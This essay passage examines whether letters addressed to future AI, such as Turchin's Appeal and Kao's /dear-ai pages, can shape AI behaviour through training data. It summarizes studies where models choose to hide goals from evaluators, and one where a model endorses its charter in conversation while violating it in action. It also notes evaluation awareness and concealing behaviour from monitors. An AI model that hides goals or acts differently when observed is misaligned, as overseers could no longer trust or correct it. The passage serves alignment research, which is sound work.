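During pretraining, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model to make its predictions more accurate. A model trained on thousands of accounts of AIs deceiving their makers gets better at predicting such accounts. If someone then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may predict that the assistant will deceive people, and so deceive them itself.

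The objection that the AI already knows everything doesn't apply here, because the text affects the AI before it knows much. But the quality of the arguments may matter less than what the text leads the model to expect of AIs. A strong argument might do nothing, while a weak one might do good if it appeared in a convincing account of an AI behaving well.

Turchin mostly wanted to persuade. He imagined an AI reading millions of books, starting with those about AI. By 2023, the *Appeal* was also meant to influence training data, although it is still a series of arguments. One commenter wanted a version for Chinese AIs. Another reader advised Turchin to find an editor and publish his message in several places, to make it more likely to end up in an AI's training data.

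Later writers planned for this from the start. Chakrabarti says he intends his letter to end up in training data. He also wants to move it to a system based on a blockchain, a shared record that no single person controls, where many people and language models could propose amendments. Byrne (2025), in *An open letter to future AI*, says he wrote in the way that training runs were most likely to pick up. He put a copy on GitHub and made the opening look like a computer's settings file, with entries such as "init_breathing = true". This might get the letter into a collection of computer code, but a developer's quality filter could discard it as junk.

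### Asking ChatGPT about Turchin's letter

Five years after Turchin posted his message, a LessWrong reader wondered whether it had reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Someone tested this by giving ChatGPT Turchin's name and the first words of the title, "Message to any". ChatGPT completed the title as "Message to any future intelligence: How to be kind to the future". It said the article advised people to preserve knowledge and the diversity of life, think in long time scales, behave ethically and stay open to new ideas.

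The commenter concluded that ChatGPT knew the message but had "hilariously inverted the idea". Turchin asks a future AI to be kind to humans, but ChatGPT described humans being kind to future beings. Another reader was delighted that the mistake implied humans would survive long enough to be kind to anyone.

The test doesn't really show that ChatGPT had learned the message. ChatGPT got the title wrong and could have guessed everything else from the prompt. A better test would include questions about details that nobody could guess, such as the "person X" who may authorize new versions, and about invented articles, to see whether ChatGPT described those just as confidently.

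Even if a model could summarize Turchin's arguments perfectly, that would show only that it remembered them. It might still not act on them, just as people can recite advertisements for products they never buy.

### The 2026 pretraining study

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that writing about AI can affect how an AI behaves. The researchers trained language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI in their training data. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The basic training data contained 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

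The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most of the discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9 per cent of the data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, which they generated with other language models. One model's extra documents described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving badly.

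The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible answers. In one example, an AI is designing its own successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They included news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots. In the good versions, the AI chose the right action, and the document explained why it had avoided the other one.

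The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Adding the good documents reduced this to 9 per cent. The rate also fell, from 40 to 6 per cent, on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the model had done more than memorize answers.

They then trained every model in the same way to be a chat assistant, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. They also tested models that were trained on the extra documents only in a short final stage of pretraining. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action on the questions the documents covered.

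| What the model read about AI | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 15% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 46% |

The model trained on the good documents scored 36 percentage points higher than the ordinary one, and 22 of those points remained after the assistant training. The effect was large and lasting, but it was measured on two-choice questions. The models were too small to carry out long tasks, and the researchers didn't use the reinforcement learning that is now common at leading companies. A model that picks the right answer about designing a successor might still behave differently when actually designing one.

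The kind of document also mattered. Tice and colleagues separately tested adding fiction with kindly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well, although they contained more text than the short final stage used. The researchers suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or that small models can't apply lessons from gentle stories to dangerous situations. The successful documents also closely resembled the test questions, which may have made them seem more effective than they would be in other situations.

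### One letter among billions of words

The *Appeal* has about 2,800 words, or roughly 3,700 tokens. The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens of good documents, as much text as a million and a half letters of that length. One copy of the *Appeal* would have been about one part in 150 million of their training data.

The researchers suggest that much less text might have been enough, because most of the change during the later part of pretraining came early in that stage. In the final-stage version, they used only half a billion tokens. They leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for a larger model or the number would have to grow with the rest of the data. Either way, one letter seems unlikely to have a measurable effect.

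Letter writers also can't decide when a model sees their work, because only the developer controls the order of the training documents. Turchin wanted the AI to read his message as early as possible, but before assistant training, documents had the largest effect when they came last. A developer who liked the idea could have a language model write millions of suitable documents instead of using the letter, as these researchers did.

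### What later training can undo

A letter is most needed when other training has given an AI a dangerous goal. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well the effect of documents survives when other training gives an AI a competing motive. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk's charter requires it to share the work fairly among qualified crews, and the competing motive is to hire whoever is cheapest.

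Researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then showed it 8,192 worked examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so either fairness or cost could explain the choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers repeated the training but changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, so that the clerk hired the cheapest crew instead of the fair one. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to the two models would have had trouble telling them apart.

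They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, to train a model that reasons in words before it acts. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then hired the cheapest crew. The researchers don't know whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. An AI could similarly memorize Turchin's message, quote it in its reasoning and still kill everyone.

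Another of their experiments is even less encouraging for letters. The examples in it left out two of the charter's seven rules. A model that had never read about the charter followed those two rules 19 per cent of the time, while a model that had read documents that included demonstrations of them did so 53 per cent of the time. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the demonstrations with descriptions. The letters contain plenty of description and argument but hardly any demonstrations of an AI sparing people.

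Baines and colleagues worked mainly with one simple, fictional task, and they expect companies to have better methods. They cite Anthropic research which found that documents about the principles it wants its models to follow improved the models' behaviour in new situations, and that the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. But they also cite OpenAI researchers who found that such effects tended to disappear when they trained models to reason. How well the effects last may depend largely on whether later training supports what the documents taught, and the training of a paperclip maximizer presumably wouldn't.

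### Teaching the behaviour the letters fear

Turchin himself worried that existing writing about AI might teach an AI to be dangerous. He compared it to writing about biological weapons, which the researcher Sonia Ouagrham-Gormley criticized for making such weapons look easier to produce than they are, and so more attractive to terrorists. He concluded that everyone who writes about AI should be more careful, because AIs will read what they write.

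His own message has the same problem. It retells the story of the paperclip maximizer, explains why an AI might want to kill people and discusses how it could make itself indestructible. The *Appeal* addresses a reader who is considering killing everyone, and at the end allows for one "still intent upon reallocating our atoms". In the documents that improved the models, an AI considered doing something harmful and decided against it for good reasons. The letters give reasons but don't show an AI making that decision. A model might learn from them mainly that powerful AIs are expected to want people dead.

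Threats could add to the harm, because a text that warns of hidden traps and secret tests portrays humans and AIs as enemies. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may still need to filter out some material, such as detailed accounts of how people monitor an AI's reasoning, because it could help a model infer when people are observing it. Their filter targeted discussion of AI, especially hostile depictions of intelligent machines, so it would probably have removed the letters too.

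The evidence that such writing does harm is mixed. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data reduced the rate of bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI has a bad influence overall. Adding documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining raised the rate to 51 per cent, but after assistant training that model did better than the ordinary one. The researchers think that knowing what bad behaviour looks like may have made it easier to train away. When those documents were added only at the end, however, the harm lasted. A few letters scattered across the web, whether frightening or kind, would probably make little difference.

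The wording may matter as well. Baines and colleagues cite research on "negation neglect", in which models learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations. A letter that repeatedly asks an AI not to kill people contains many negations. If a model learned the association between AIs and killing better than it learned the word "not", the letter would work against its author's purpose.

These findings suggest that a writer who wanted to influence training could write a different sort of letter, a story about an AI that finds itself able to take over, thinks about the people who would die, and decides to leave them alone. Most of the story would have to be about the decision and the reasons for it. Its purpose would be to make a paperclip maximizer less likely, so it wouldn't have to persuade one that already exists.

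### The "/dear-ai" letters

In 2026, the blogger George Kao began asking people to write friendly letters to future AI and publish them on their own websites, on a page called "/dear-ai". His own letter thanks Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. He says he doesn't know whether AI feels anything but has decided to treat it with care anyway. He hopes that AI will use power justly, tell the truth even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, care for those who can't help it in return, remain open to good reasons and be dependable. He most wanted a future AI to read the line saying that nobody, including the AI, should have to prove they deserve to exist.

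Kao often thanks the AI systems he works with, but he has turned off the setting that lets companies train on his conversations, to protect his clients' privacy. He also believes that a model trained on conversations learns mostly from its own replies, while a model trained on a web page learns from every word. He therefore chose a public page, and cites the fall from 45 to 9 per cent as a reason to think it might help.

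Kao gives practical advice that the earlier letter writers didn't. He suggests that people check whether their websites block the programs that collect text for AI companies, because Cloudflare, a large hosting service, now blocks them by default on new sites. He also advises people to use their own words. Developers filter out identical copies when they prepare training data, so reposting the *Appeal* may not help. Kao would like the idea to spread like "/now" pages, on which people say what they are currently doing. One directory lists more than 4,000 of these pages.

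The letters contain no threats and don't portray AI as a killer, so they are less likely to teach a model anything harmful. They would not persuade a paperclip maximizer, which would care about being dependable only if that produced paperclips. As training data, they have the same weakness as the kindly fiction, because they name good qualities but don't show an AI choosing them when it could gain by doing otherwise.

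Kao hopes for thousands of letters, or even millions. At 400 words each, it would take about ten million letters to match the amount of text in the study's good documents, or about one million to match the documents in its short final stage. Four thousand letters would come to roughly two million tokens, less than half a per cent of the final-stage text.

### How to test a letter

Researchers could measure the effect on training directly, because Tice and colleagues have released their models, documents and questions. They could take several copies of the model that read ordinary web text and give each a short final stage of pretraining with a different kind of extra text:

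- many differently worded versions of Turchin's message;
- the same versions without the threats and the descriptions of killing;
- letters like Kao's;
- stories in which an AI reads such a letter and decides to spare people;
- text of the same length that has nothing to do with AI.

All the copies would then get the same assistant training and answer the same questions, along with some new ones about sparing people. Repeating this with 1 letter, 100 letters and 10,000 letters would show how much text it takes to make a difference. The researchers could also add a few examples of harmful behaviour to the later training, to see whether the effect survived.

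Researchers would need a separate test for persuasion, using a model that has finished training. They would give it a goal and a simulated task in which harming people would help achieve that goal. While working, it would come across the letter in some runs, a simple request not to hurt anyone in others, and an irrelevant text of the same length in the rest. If the simple request worked as well as the letter, the arguments would have added nothing. The researchers would also have to allow for evaluation awareness, since a letter about simulated tests might remind the model that it could be in one.

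A model trained to be helpful may already care about people, so the fairest test would use one that researchers had trained to pursue an unrelated goal. The researchers would also need many runs to detect an effect as small as the one Turchin expects. If the model harmed people in 50 per cent of runs without the letter and 49 per cent with it, they would need about 40,000 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
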